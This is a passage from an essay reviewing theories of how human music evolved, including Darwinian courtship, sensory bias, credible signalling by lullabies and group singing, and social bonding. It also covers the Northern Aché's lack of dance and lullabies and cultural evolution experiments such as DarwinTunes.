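Richard Prum, an ornithologist at Yale, argues that biologists should treat the Fisher–Lande process as their null hypothesis, the explanation they assume until evidence rules it out. His slogan is "beauty happens", and he compares ornaments to houses in a property bubble, whose prices rise because other people are buying. He complains that when researchers find no link between an ornament and a male's quality, they decide they haven't looked hard enough, so only positive results count as evidence. Gould and Lewontin made a similar complaint about adaptive stories in general.

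Prum traces the dispute to Darwin, who wrote that female birds have standards of beauty, and Alfred Russel Wallace, who thought females could favour an ornament only if it went with health or vigour. Most biologists today are closer to Wallace. Prum quotes Grafen, who wrote that it would be "methodologically wicked" to believe in the Fisher–Lande mechanism without abundant proof.

The usual reply to Prum is that choosing a mate is rarely without drawbacks. A female who visits several bowers spends time and energy, and a predator may catch her on the way. When theorists added even a small drawback of this kind to Lande's model, the preference tended to die out, unless mutations kept damaging the ornament so that females always gained something by choosing a male with a good one. Many ornaments also carry information, as studies of parasites in satin bowerbirds show.

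Borgia's group adds that decorations suit the places where the birds display. In one group of bowerbirds, species that live on foggy ridges use mostly black objects, while close relatives on sunlit slopes use many bright colours. Bright objects are worth collecting only where females can see them. This is good evidence that males' choices are not arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why females want to see coloured objects. Prum's null hypothesis may be the best available explanation, but it is convenient for him, since any ornament with no known benefit can be counted as support for it.

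Some preferences, however, are older than the ornaments they favour. Biologists call this sensory bias or sensory exploitation, and *A Taste for the Beautiful* (Ryan, 2018) gives examples from fish. Female guppies prefer males with more orange, and guppies of both sexes like orange fruit, so females may be attracted to orange males because they are attracted to orange food. Male swordtails have a long extension of the tail fin called a sword. Alexandra Basolo attached artificial swords to males of a related species that has none, and the females preferred these males, which suggests that the preference evolved before the sword.

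Pinker's account of music is much the same, with musicians in the place of male guppies. But orange spread among guppies because orange males mated more, whereas people can find out by experiment what pleases other people. Satin bowerbirds do not fit the idea that colour preferences in displays come from colour preferences in food, because the colours they like best as decorations tend to be the ones they like least in food.

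### From birdsong to jokes

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin compared music to birdsong and supposed that our ancestors, before they could speak, "endeavoured to charm each other with musical notes and rhythm". He allowed that males, females or both might have done the charming.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller extended the theory to art, humour and much else in *The Mating Mind* (2000), where he described the mind's most impressive abilities as "courtship tools, evolved to attract and entertain sexual partners". He leaned towards Wallace's side of the old dispute. A large share of our genes affect the brain, so harmful mutations are likely to make a person a little less quick or skilful. A good joke or a difficult tune would then be a sign of good genes that a dull person could not easily fake. Miller also thought that both sexes choose, because men often help to raise their children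 and so have reason to be choosy too. Women as well as men should therefore have evolved to show off.

As evidence, Miller noted that interest in music peaks in adolescence and that young men produce more music than women. Both facts have other plausible explanations. Adolescents have free time, and they care about their friends' opinions as well as sex. Women have had much less access than men to musical training and careers.

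Supporters of the theory also point to music's drawbacks. *Attractiveness Ratings for Musicians and Non-musicians* suggests that music could have attracted predators and enemies, kept weaker members of the group awake, and used up time that people needed for finding food, so it must have brought some advantage. This is reasonable, but the advantage could have been something other than courtship, and nobody has measured the drawbacks.

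The courtship explanation also depends on how freely our ancestors chose their partners. Traditions of Conflict's *Sexual Selection Through Mate Choice Does Not Explain the Evolution of Art* opens by quoting Darwin, who wrote that women had free or almost free choice only in "civilised nations", and that even there men's wealth and position influenced whom women chose. If families arranged most marriages, as they do in many societies, a talented singer would have had to impress the bride's parents.

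### Do musicians and artists have more partners?

If art and music evolved as courtship displays, people who are good at them should do well in courtship. Nettle and Clegg (2006), in *Schizotypy, Creativity and Mating Success in Humans*, surveyed 425 British adults, including poets and visual artists, and found that the serious artists and poets had had more sexual partners than people who did little creative work. Clegg, Nettle and Miell (2011), in *Status and Mating Success Amongst Visual Artists*, studied 236 artists and found that the more successful artists had had more partners only among the men.

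These results fit Miller's theory, but they would also be expected if fame of any kind attracts partners, or if unconventional people are more likely both to become artists and to have many partners. A better test would study ordinary people with all levels of ability.

*Did sexual selection shape human music?* (Mosing, Verweij and colleagues, 2014) used data from more than 10,000 Swedish twins. An article in Pacific Standard, *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All*, describes the design. In 2005 or 2006 the twins, born between 1959 and 1985, reported their number of sexual partners and their age at first intercourse. In 2012–13 they reported how many children they had and took an IQ test. They also took listening tests of musical aptitude, covering pitch, melody and rhythm, and rated their musical achievement from one (not engaged in music at all) to seven (a professional with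 major recognition).

Men with higher musical achievement had more children. Every other link between music and mating was either statistically insignificant or the opposite of what the courtship theory predicts. Men and women with high musical aptitude first had intercourse later than others, and people with higher musical aptitude or achievement were less inclined to short-term relationships. Two musical measures, four mating measures and two sexes make sixteen comparisons, so one significant result in the predicted direction gives the theory little support.

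Because the study used twins, Mosing and colleagues could also estimate how much of the variation in musical aptitude was genetic. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers can make this estimate by comparing the two kinds of pair. Genes accounted for an estimated 38 per cent of the differences in musical aptitude among men and 51 per cent among women. Many of the same genes influenced IQ, with a genetic correlation of 0.56 in men and 0.31 in women. These results fit one part of Miller's theory fairly well, since they suggest that a person's musical ability is some guide to their intelligence, but musical ability did not bring people more partners in this sample.

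There are several ways to defend the theory. The team suggested that musical people might attract better partners rather than more partners, or that music might advertise discipline and reliability, which matter more in a father than in a lover. The one positive result would fit that. *How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction* points out that most of the measures were designed for other purposes. Modern Swedes also have contraception, which weakens the link between having partners and having children, and their lives differ from our ancestors' in many ways. These points are fair, but they make the theory harder to test and give no reason to believe it.

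### Composers, faces and the menstrual cycle

Other researchers have asked whether music makes people more attractive. Some start from the idea that women are more drawn to signs of good genes during the fertile part of the menstrual cycle, at least in a short-term partner. Filippi, Charlton and Fitch (2012), in *Do Women Prefer More Complex Music around Ovulation?*, tested this with ovulation kits and computer-generated pieces. Women generally preferred the more complex pieces, but the time of the month made no difference.

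Benjamin Charlton then asked about composers instead of music. In *If music be the food of love, play something complex*, Bealing (2014) reports that nearly 1,500 women took part, none of them pregnant, breastfeeding or using hormonal contraception. One group judged the complexity of four similar piano pieces, which ranged from a few chords in a simple rhythm to many chords in an off-beat one. Another group heard a simpler and a more complex piece and chose which composer they would prefer as a partner. According to Science News' *Could the menstrual cycle have shaped the evolution of music?*, about three-quarters of the women near ovulation chose the composer of the more complex piece for a short-term relationship, while the other women split evenly. The menstrual cycle had no effect on the choice of a long-term partner, or on the choice between visual artists in a control experiment.

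This large difference may not be reliable, because Charlton compared different women with one another and estimated their fertility from the cycle length they reported, which is less accurate than an ovulation test. The pieces were also very basic. *Musical Malpractice* (2014), a letter to the journal, objected that they were arguably not music at all. The lack of an effect for visual artists also fits poorly with Miller's theory, which covers painting too.

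The bigger problem is that larger studies have given little support to the underlying idea that women's preferences shift with the menstrual cycle. *Time perception of attractive male faces and voices* mentions a study that followed 584 women and found no significant link between changes in their hormones and their preference for masculine faces. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have produced conflicting results about whether preferences shift at all. Charlton's result therefore needs a direct replication with ovulation tests before it can support a theory of music.

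In *Misattribution of musical arousal increases sexual attraction towards opposite-sex faces in females*, Marin, Schober and colleagues (2017) played 25 seconds of nineteenth-century piano music to 64 women and 32 men, then showed them a face of the opposite sex for two seconds. The women found the faces more attractive and more desirable as dates after music than after silence, especially if the music was exciting and complex. The men's ratings did not change significantly. Ratings by fertile and infertile women did not differ significantly, but the team had calculated that it needed about 110 women to test this properly.

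The faces had nothing to do with the music, so the women were not judging anybody's talent. The music probably excited them, and they attributed some of the excitement to the face, as people do after a roller-coaster ride. Since roller coasters can have this effect without having evolved for courtship, the result doesn't by itself show that music evolved for it. Marin and Gingras (2024), in *How music-induced emotions affect sexual attraction*, describe a follow-up in which the participants believed that the people in the photographs were playing the music. Women again gave higher ratings on both questions, and men were now more willing to date the supposed performers, though they didn't find them better-looking.

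Madison, Holmquist and Vestin combined faces of three levels of attractiveness with improvisations of three levels of skill. Better playing raised nearly all the ratings, including those of intelligence and parenting skill, but a more attractive face raised them much more. People seem to find musical skill attractive, which is some support for Darwin, but they presumably find many other accomplishments attractive too, including recent ones that cannot have evolved to attract mates.

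### Music outside courtship

A common objection is that courtship displays usually differ between the sexes, and music hardly does. *Sex Differences in Human Music Perception are Negligible* (2023) reports tests of 360,009 men and 194,291 women from 208 countries. Men's and women's average scores differed by at most 0.11 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary, and neither sex was consistently better. The paper concludes that music is unlikely to have evolved through sexual selection.

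This conclusion is too strong. As Marin and Gingras reply, both sexes need to hear music well if one performs and the other judges. Female bowerbirds never build bowers, but they evidently judge them well. A test of listening therefore cannot show which sex evolved to perform. If both sexes choose, as Miller supposed, they should also perform similarly, and Darwin did not expect them to differ. But a large difference between the sexes would also have fit the theory, which weakens this defence.

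People sing long before and long after they can have children, which is a difficulty for the idea that singing is a courtship display. Children may be practising, as young male bowerbirds do for years before any female takes an interest in them. Singing in old age is harder to explain, but people often keep up what they enjoyed when they were young, and selection would do little to remove a harmless habit.

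A more serious difficulty is that most music is not courtship. People sing at work, at funerals and to babies, and some researchers think that music began as a signal sent by parents or whole groups. Mehr and colleagues found that listeners recognised love songs only slightly more often than chance, although these should be the easiest to recognise if music originally served courtship. Marin and Gingras reply that love songs are a poor guide to music's origins, because songs with words came late and romantic couples as we know them may have too. In *Love songs and serenades*, Bamford, Vigl and colleagues (2024) propose two kinds of music-making: virtuoso performance for attracting partners, and singing or moving in time together for bonding with them. If so, courtship could explain virtuoso performances such as guitar solos, but it would not explain why people sing in choirs.

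People also play and sing when they are alone. This is less of a problem for the courtship explanation, because male satin bowerbirds often display in their bowers with no other bird present. Borgia and Wingfield suggest that displaying might lower the male's stress. Whatever the reason, a behaviour that evolved to impress an audience can evidently occur without one, and the same might be true of a violinist playing alone.

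Darwin's courtship theory has more trouble explaining listeners, who spend hours with recordings of people who are far away or dead. On his theory, their listening would be a detached proxy: a taste that evolved for choosing good performers as mates but no longer leads to them. The Swedish data on mating can't settle this, because they concern how well people hear and play music, not how much they want it. *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* (Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues, 2025) found that the genes behind people's enjoyment of music are partly different from those behind their ability to perceive it and from those behind their general sensitivity to rewards. To test the courtship theory of the desire for music, researchers would have to find out whether the people who enjoy music most choose partners who are more musical, and whether they have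 more children or grandchildren as a result.

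## Lullabies and group singing as signals or bonds

Courtship does not explain very well why parents sing to their babies or why groups of people sing in time. In 2021 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published two long articles with rival explanations, along with 60 commentaries by 109 researchers. The psychologist Samuel Mehr, who had also led the study of songs around the world, argued with three colleagues that song evolved as a signal listeners could trust. The musicologist Patrick Savage and six colleagues argued that it evolved because it binds people together.

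### Proof of attention

A mother is equally related to all her children, but each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, and four times as closely as to a half-sibling. A baby's genes therefore do best if it gets more of its mother's attention than is best for her genes. In *Origins of music in credible signaling*, Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021) think this conflict intensified during human evolution. Human babies are helpless for a long time, and mothers in foraging societies give birth about twice as often as chimpanzees, so several small children compete for care at once.

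A baby can easily tell whether it is getting milk, but not whether anyone is paying attention to it. A parent who is looking at the baby may be thinking about something else, and a parent who is holding it may be asleep. Singing is better evidence of attention because the sound shows how close the parent is, and a parent who is singing cannot be talking to another adult. A parent who slows down or sings more quietly as the baby settles must also be watching it. This signal is hard to fake because a parent would have to do most of what paying attention involves.

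On this account, lullabies developed from the contact calls primates use to keep track of one another, and melody came from lullabies. Lullabies are very widespread, though the Northern Aché reportedly have none. In Mehr's online guessing experiment, they were the easiest songs to recognise after dance songs. In another experiment, Constance Bainbridge, Mila Bertolo and their colleagues, including Mehr, played foreign lullabies and other foreign songs to 144 American infants. Heart rates and other bodily signs showed that the infants relaxed more during the lullabies. However, slow, soft sounds may calm babies for reasons unrelated to music, so a by-product theory can also explain this result.

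A bolder prediction concerns genes that act differently depending on which parent they came from. A mother's other children may have a different father, so a baby's siblings are less likely to share the genes it got from its father than those it got from its mother. The father's genes therefore gain more if the baby is demanding. Babies with Angelman syndrome, who lack the mother's contribution from one region of chromosome 15, have huge appetites, sleep little and smile a lot. Babies with Prader–Willi syndrome, who lack the father's contribution from that region, sleep a great deal and often cannot suckle.

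If song satisfies a demand for attention, it should affect people with Angelman syndrome less than usual and people with Prader–Willi syndrome more. Mehr and his collaborators found this pattern in how much music relaxes each group. This is the most impressive evidence for the attention theory, because few other theories of music would have led anyone to look for it. But both syndromes affect the brain in many ways, and people with Prader–Willi syndrome also have trouble perceiving pitch.

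### Proof of an alliance

Anyone who hears five different wolves howling at once knows that the pack has at least five members. Biologists call this kind of signal an index, and listeners can trust it because the thing it indicates produces it. A well-coordinated performance can also show how practised the performers are. Pairs of magpie-larks, Australian birds that sing duets, coordinate better the longer they have been together. When experimenters played recordings of duets in the birds' territories, resident males sang more in response to well-coordinated duets than to poorly coordinated ones, presumably because a practised pair is a more serious threat.

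Mehr and colleagues suggest that our ancestors advertised their territory in a similar way, and later used the same displays to attract allies. Human groups can maintain only so many alliances, so they have reason to compare potential allies. An evening of dancing at a feast lets guests judge how well their hosts cooperate, which they would otherwise need much longer to observe. Strangers cannot produce a complicated performance on demand, and a group that has rehearsed one for months has already cooperated for that long. This makes the signal hard to fake, even if singing takes little energy. A bowerbird similarly needs years of practice to perform its display.

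In a survey of nearly 10,000 bird species, defending a territory predicted communal singing more than twice as strongly as having stable social bonds did. The evidence from people is weaker. Listeners in one experiment thought musicians made a better coalition when their instruments were in time than when they were consistently out of time. But they did not rate synchronised playing above scrambled playing, which is a problem for the theory because scrambled playing is not coordinated either. In another experiment, people who heard others marching judged them more formidable if they were in step. These judgements depended on how coordinated the marchers seemed, not on how close they seemed to one another.

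### Grooming for large groups

In *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*, Savage, Loui and colleagues (2020) start with how monkeys and apes maintain friendships, mostly by grooming one another in pairs. An animal that groomed each of its companions for ten minutes a day would spend just over three hours grooming in a group of 20, and more than eight in a group of 50. As human groups grew, people needed a way to bond with many others at once. Laughter can bond several people at once, but they can't sustain it for as long as singing and dancing, which in many societies continue until morning.

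The team thinks music does this partly by being predictable. A regular beat lets everyone predict when the next sound is due, and metre, the grouping of beats into strong and weak ones, lets people do different things within the same pattern. Scales limit singers to a few pitches, so they can match one another more easily, and repetition makes a song easy to learn. When a prediction comes true, the brain's reward system responds, using the chemical messenger dopamine. The team thinks that singing and dancing together also releases endorphins, the body's own opiates, and the hormone oxytocin, and that people come to associate the resulting pleasure with whoever is there, which makes them want to make music with those people again.

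The evidence for endorphins is indirect because they are difficult to measure in the brain. Researchers instead measure how much pain people can bear, which should rise with endorphin levels. Pain tolerance rises after singing and after dancing in time with others, but not if the dancers have taken naltrexone, a drug that blocks opiates. The evidence for oxytocin is weaker.

Savage and colleagues, like Patel in his later work on beat-keeping, think that culture and genes changed each other, as when dairy farming gave an advantage to people who could digest milk as adults. They don't claim that music began as an adaptation. People may have invented some simple form of singing or drumming together, or stumbled on it as a by-product of another ability. Those who enjoyed it and were good at it made more friends and allies, and left more descendants. Their descendants could then invent more elaborate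 music, which gave an advantage to people with still more musical ability. They suppose that this cycle repeated many times, perhaps over more than a million years, with beat-keeping, singing in tune and other abilities developing at different stages.

### Do people bond by singing?

Many experiments suggest that making music together makes people friendlier. Savage and colleagues cite one in which young children shared more after a musical game than after a similar game without music. In another, 14-month-olds were more helpful to an unfamiliar woman who sang a song they knew from a parent than to one who sang a song they didn't know. Adults in singing classes felt close to their classmates sooner than adults in other classes. Singers reported larger changes in how connected they felt after singing in a choir of more than 80 people than after singing in a smaller one, as the theory predicts.

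The main weakness of this research is that participants can often guess what the experimenters hope to find. After dancing in step with a stranger, they may say they like the stranger because that seems to be the expected answer. Mehr made this criticism in a paper with Adena Schachner, one of Savage's co-authors. Savage's team replies that synchrony still made people friendlier in a virtual-reality experiment designed to rule out such effects.

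Even if the bonding effect is real, it may not be specific to music. Reviews that pooled many experiments could not separate the effect of music or a steady beat from the effect of other coordination, such as making the same movements. Soldiers who drill together and rowers who row together may bond just as well without music.

### Objections and replies

Mehr and colleagues' main objection is that music's effect on bonding doesn't show that music evolved to produce it. Stroking a dog calms people, but nobody thinks that stroking dogs evolved for that purpose. Similarly, endorphins may explain how singing makes people feel close, but not why human bodies respond to singing in this way. If a mutation prevented music from making one member of a choir generous, the others would still grow fonder of that person and more willing to help, and the mutant would accept their help without giving any.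 The mutation should therefore spread, and the bonding effect should disappear.

They also doubt that groups needed music to hold together. Friends walking through a dangerous neighbourhood at night stay close because it is safer, even though they keep bumping into one another. And if people did need to coordinate, talking would usually take less effort than singing, which is why the cox of a rowing boat just shouts "row!"

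Savage, Loui and colleagues, in *Toward inclusive theories of the evolution of musicality*, answer that living in groups has drawbacks even when it is worthwhile, so selection would favour anything that reduced those drawbacks. They also argue that the benefits go to individuals, because members of a group do not all bond equally and those with more or stronger friendships do better. This answers the objection that their theory only works if selection acts on whole groups. It is a less complete answer to the problem of the mutant who has plenty of friends and gives them nothing. To solve that problem, they would need to show that people notice and avoid companions who don't return their affection, which is plausible but has little to do with music.

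They object that the signalling theory does not explain where the cohesion comes from. If singing only advertises an alliance, something else must have created it, and one commentary criticised the theory for making the origin of cohesion "somebody else's problem". They also ask why group songs so often have a steady beat, which helps outsiders join in, when a display meant to prove long practice ought to be difficult to join. If the aim were only to show numbers, everyone could shout at once, as frogs do.

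Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a productive evolutionary understanding of music*, concede that social bonding is a plausible result of signalling, because people who perform together also learn something about one another's willingness to cooperate. They say their theory was never meant to explain every use of music. They also defend its account of lullabies against two commentators, who pointed out that hunter-gatherers carry their babies most of the time, so the babies hardly need proof of attention. Mehr's team replies that hunter-gatherers do put babies down, and that a single lapse of attention could be fatal. They also reject the suggestion that talking to a baby would do just as well, arguing that singing is harder to combine with a conversation and soothes babies better.

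Savage and colleagues counted only three commentaries that seemed convinced by the case against social bonding, though they describe their ratings as subjective. They now treat signalling as one part of bonding, while Mehr's team treats bonding as one result of signalling. The remaining disagreement is about which came first. The signalling theory seems to better explain why listeners should care about a performance, and the bonding theory why people enjoy taking part in one.

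### Singing while digging for tubers

Most research on music among hunter-gatherers has concentrated on ceremonies. Chittar, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts*, studied singing during everyday work. Researchers had followed five Mbendjele BaYaka women in the Republic of the Congo on trips into the forest in 2015 and 2016, recording whom they were with and when they sang. The team divided the women's search for wild tubers into 1,704 bouts of searching and digging. The women sang in 316 of these bouts (18.5 per cent).

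To estimate how well two people knew each other, the team divided the time it had observed them together by the time it had observed at least one of them. If it saw one woman for 100 hours and another for 60, and saw them together for 40 of those hours, their score would be 40 / (100 + 60 − 40), or about 0.33. People who were always together would score 1.

The women sang most in large groups of people they did not know well. Familiarity made much more difference in larger groups. The team estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in familiarity reduced the odds of singing by nearly 60 per cent in a group one standard deviation larger than average, but by only about 12 per cent in a group one standard deviation smaller than average.

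Chittar and colleagues take this as support for the signalling theory. They suggest that women sing to show less familiar companions that they mean to cooperate, and simply talk to people who already trust them. But they also call singing an "icebreaker", and the bonding theory says that music is for bringing people closer in this way. The companions were members of the same foraging party, not a rival group listening from a distance, and the study did not measure how strong or well-practised the coalition was. The result therefore fits both theories about equally well, though it would be harder to reconcile with the idea that singing only strengthens existing friendships.

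The women were also much more likely to sing during bouts in which they carried a baby for longer. This fits the idea that mothers sing to babies to show attention, although a baby in its mother's arms would seem to need less proof of it than one somebody else is carrying. A simpler explanation is that a long bout gives a woman more time both to carry a baby and to sing, and the statistical model did not adjust for bout length. The team also did not record whether the babies were crying. Because the study covered only five women, all from one community, it is only a useful start.

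### Lions, carcasses and war

The same study tested whether people sing to keep dangerous animals away. BaYaka women say that singing loudly in the forest stops them from startling elephants, gorillas and leopards. If they sing for this reason, they should have sung more when they were far from the village, especially in large groups, but neither distance nor its combination with group size significantly affected how much they sang. Chittar and colleagues point out that hunters had probably driven most large animals out of the area.

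In *Three evolutionary functions of human music*, Jordania (2026) names defence against predators as the first of music's original purposes. Most animals that sing live in trees or can fly, and many of them go quiet on the ground, where predators might hear them. Jordania supposes that the ancestors of chimpanzees and gorillas fell silent for this reason, while ours kept singing and used the noise to frighten predators. Skunks and other animals with warning displays also make themselves conspicuous instead of hiding.

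The second purpose Jordania proposes for group singing was getting food. Cut marks on some ancient bones lie on top of tooth marks, so early humans sometimes reached a carcass after a predator had fed on it. Jordania thinks groups chanting and stamping in time could have driven lions from their kills. The third purpose was preparing for war. Rhythm and song would have reduced fear and put fighters into what he calls a "battle trance", in which they acted as one.

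The proposal usefully names particular dangers that music could have helped people survive, but it has little direct evidence. Nobody knows whether our tree-living ancestors sang, and early humans could have frightened lions by throwing stones and yelling. Jordania also emphasises dissonance, the rough sound of notes that are close in pitch, because it can make a small group sound like a large one. That might well work on lions, but it is a problem for the idea that rivals could trust group singing as a measure of numbers. Podlipniak (2025), in *The role of musical pitch in long‐distance defensive signaling*, proposes almost the opposite, that early humans deterred rival groups from a distance by matching one another's pitches.

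### What the singers want

Hardly any singer has these purposes in mind. A father singing at three in the morning wants the baby to go to sleep, and a choir member may just want to sing Handel's *Messiah*. Under all of these theories, though, the wish to sing or to hear singing is a proxy goal. A baby's liking for song would be a proxy for getting a parent's attention, and adults' wish to sing together would be a proxy for gaining allies, close friendships or, in Jordania's account, safety and meat.

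These proxies can occur without the attention they normally indicate. The babies who relaxed to foreign lullabies were hearing recordings of strangers who were paying them no attention. Mehr and colleagues compare such cases to artificial sweeteners. They agree with Pinker that much of today's music is cheesecake, but think it builds on a smaller set of abilities that did evolve for music.

Savage and colleagues argue that someone listening alone through headphones may still get some of music's original benefit, because music often brings back memories of other people and shared tastes help to start friendships. When two commentators pointed out that the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon traditionally made music mostly alone, Savage and colleagues replied that these solo songs passed on traditional knowledge and pleased ancestors and forest spirits, which they count as social functions. If singing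 alone to a spirit is social bonding, it is hard to think of any music that would not be. A more useful test is their prediction that people with musical anhedonia, who get little pleasure from music, should have weaker social bonds. If these people turn out to have just as many close friends as others, the wish for music probably does little for friendship today, though it might have done more in the past.

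Under the bonding theory, the desire to sing together could also have started as a by-product pleasure and later become a proxy for the friendships that came with singing. The desire need not have felt any different to the singers.

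## The Northern Aché and the cultural evolution of song

The Northern Aché, an Indigenous people of eastern Paraguay, seem neither to dance together nor to sing to babies. If people had evolved to do these things, we would expect to find both everywhere. The Northern Aché number about 800, according to HealthDay's *Researchers Say Dance and Lullabies Are Learned, Not Hardwired* (2025). The anthropologist Kim Hill lived among them for 122 months between 1977 and 2020 and never saw anyone dance or sing to an infant. He told Manvir Singh, who had helped to write *Universality and diversity in human song*, and Singh urged him to publish. The two then wrote *Loss of dance and infant-directed song among the Northern Aché* (2025).

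It is hard to prove that people never do something, but Hill lived in Aché camps for ten years and is unlikely to have missed lullabies if they were common. Tarita (2025), in *This Indigenous Group Doesn't Sing to Babies or Dance*, reports that Hill speaks Aché, went on treks with forest bands and attended births and funerals. He and his colleagues also spent thousands of hours tracking what women and infants did.

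Northern Aché adults sing alone and in very few styles, apart from the church singing that missionaries introduced. Men sing mostly about hunting and women about dead relatives, and children sometimes imitate them. Nautilus' *This Plaintive Song Is From a Land Without Lullabies* (2025) prints translations of two songs that Hill's team collected in 1978. In one, a man recalls the tapirs and peccaries he has killed and says he would never interfere with his brother's wife. In the other, a woman weeps melodically between lines about her dead father, who used to cut down palm trees: "I don't hear his axe anymore." When babies fuss, parents tickle them, pull funny faces and talk to them playfully.

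### How a people could stop dancing

Singh and Hill think that the ancestors of the Northern Aché had dances and lullabies and lost them when their numbers fell. Genetic studies suggest that the Northern Aché went through several population crashes. In a small population only a few people may know a practice well, and it ends if they die before teaching anyone. The Northern Aché also lost shamanism, farming and the ability to make fire. They kept fires going by carrying burning sticks and blowing on the embers. Tarita mentions similar losses in Tasmania.

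The Southern Aché play flutes and dance together, which suggests that the ancestors of both groups did too. But the Southern Aché have adopted more from outsiders and could have learned to dance from them. According to ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025), dancing and lullabies may instead have ended when the Northern Aché settled on reservations, as puberty ceremonies and hunting magic did. Some elders can still describe customs from before that time, so asking them about dancing would be one way to choose between the two explanations.

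Singh compares lullabies and dancing to making fire, which people have to invent and learn, and not to smiling, which they don't. This comparison probably understates how surprising the finding is. Making fire without matches requires a technique that is hard to discover, but an Aché mother already knows how to sing and has a crying baby. If people have an inborn urge to sing to infants, it is apparently too weak to start the practice without an example to copy. That is a problem for any theory in which a baby's demand for song and a parent's wish to satisfy it are enough to produce lullabies. It is also awkward for Pinker, who expects people to find out what pleases them, because the Northern Aché went at least 43 years without discovering a pleasure that most of humanity knows.

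The finding does not rule out an evolved capacity for music. Aché babies might relax to a lullaby if somebody sang one, and the adults took up church singing when missionaries introduced it. Singh says that the study "doesn't refute the possibility" of genetic adaptations for dancing and for responding to lullabies. It shows that such adaptations, if they exist, are not enough to produce dancing or lullabies without a cultural tradition.

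Nobody seems to have published a formal reply, but researchers have since proposed standards for judging cases like this one. In *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago*, Bellmann, Witt and Hoeschele (2026) calculated music's minimum age from the first split among living populations. They say their date would be in doubt if a population on a very old branch of humanity lacked a basic component of musicality and could not acquire it. The Northern Aché are not on such a branch, and nobody has shown that they cannot learn to dance. Honing argues that surveys of the world's music cannot settle how it evolved, because they record what people perform and not what they can perceive. For the same reason, a survey that finds no music of a certain kind does not show that people are unable to perceive it.

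### A second kind of selection

Songs can evolve culturally without any biological evolution in the people who sing them. Singers vary what they sing, and listeners learn some versions more often than others and sing them roughly as they heard them. Bryant and Smaldino (2025), in *The cultural evolution of distortion in music*, describe social learning as a second channel of inheritance alongside genes.

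A gene spreads if its carriers leave more descendants, whereas a song spreads if people notice, enjoy, remember and copy it, whether or not they have children. Monks and nuns, for example, kept plainchant going for centuries despite their vows of celibacy. Natural selection did influence the spread of songs indirectly, by shaping whom people copy. Copying successful or admired people is often a good way to learn useful skills, but the learner may pick up their songs as well.

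### Breeding tunes by vote

In *Evolution of music by public choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) investigated how much listeners could achieve without a composer. Their program, DarwinTunes, bred loops of sound. According to Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012), each loop lasted eight seconds and had four bars of four beats, with notes from the Western twelve-tone scale. The program used plain electronic tones because some listeners might have disliked a real instrument such as the accordion.

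New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* describes the procedure. The team started with two random loops and let their descendants breed for 100 generations without selection, to build up variety. Visitors to a website then heard loops from a population of 100 and rated them from one to five. Whenever 20 loops had ratings, the program deleted the ten least popular and paired up the other ten. Each pair had four offspring, which combined the parents' digital code with random mutations, and these 20 offspring replaced the 20 rated loops. By the time of publication, 6,931 listeners had given 85,533 ratings over 2,513 generations.

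Those ratings could not show whether the music was improving, because listeners compared each loop with others of about the same generation. The team therefore asked people to rate a random sample of 2,000 loops from the whole history. Average appeal, chord clarity and rhythmic complexity all rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off. In loops that bred without any votes, the chords were much less clear and the rhythms much simpler. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, described the results as a sort of electronic dance music that "you don't want to listen to" all night.

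The plateau might mean that listeners had got what they wanted. To find out, the team used the Price equation, which divides any change in a population's average into two parts:

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*wd*)/*W*

Here *z* is a loop's appeal and *Z* is the population's average appeal. Similarly, *w* is a loop's number of offspring and *W* is the average number. The difference in appeal between a loop's offspring and the loop is *d*. The first part, a covariance, measures the extent to which more appealing loops have more offspring. The second, an average over all the loops, measures how faithfully appeal passes from parents to offspring.

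Suppose there are four loops, two with an appeal of 2 and two with an appeal of 4, so the average is 3. Only the better two breed, producing two offspring each. The covariance is 1 and *W* is 1. If the offspring are exactly as appealing as their parents, *d* is 0 and the average rises to 4. If they are one point less appealing, the second part is −1 and the average stays at 3, even though listeners are choosing just as carefully.

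Something similar happened in DarwinTunes. As the loops became more intricate, mixing two good ones was more likely to lose what made them good, for example by producing a loop with two basslines and no tune. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* adds that the team estimated the most appealing combination of chords and rhythm, and that the loops had not reached it. Listeners could therefore have enjoyed better music than the program was able to pass on.

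DarwinTunes shows that ordinary preferences can turn noise into something recognisably musical, but not that these preferences are inborn, since the scale and the beat were there from the start and the listeners had heard Western music all their lives. Sharon Levy, who teaches music literature at the Juilliard School, also objected that much of what people value in Western music depends on how a composer develops material over time, and an eight-second loop is too short for that.

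### Copying without choosing

Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, raised a more basic objection. The changes in DarwinTunes were random, as mutations are, but people who pass on a song change it in ways that suit their own minds. Claidière and colleagues cited experiments in which each person learns an artificial language from the previous learner's attempts. The language acquires basic features of real languages even though nobody chooses the best version.

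The same happens with music in these transmission chains. The first participant hears drum patterns and tries to reproduce them, and the second copies the first's version, mistakes included. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a paper on whether changes in artistic taste count as cumulative progress, reports that the patterns quickly acquire features that rhythms share around the world. Each version is copied once, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero and all the change comes from the transmission term. Imperfect copying makes the patterns more musical because people forget what is irregular and replace it with something that fits, whereas in DarwinTunes it ruined good loops.

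*Large-scale iterated singing experiments reveal oral transmission mechanisms underlying music evolution* extends this to melodies. Melodies soon became alike when people copied one another's singing, but changed slowly and in different directions when people repeatedly copied their own. Individual quirks presumably cancel out as a melody passes between singers, while shared tendencies accumulate. The paper traces these tendencies to the limits of the voice and of short-term memory, and to the music that participants already knew, so such experiments cannot show what people who had never heard music would do.

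A melody can survive a transmission chain because it is easy to remember and sing, even if nobody likes it much, just as an advertising jingle can stick in the head of someone who dislikes it. The popularity of a kind of music is therefore not a reliable measure of how much people want it.

### Learning to like a harsh noise

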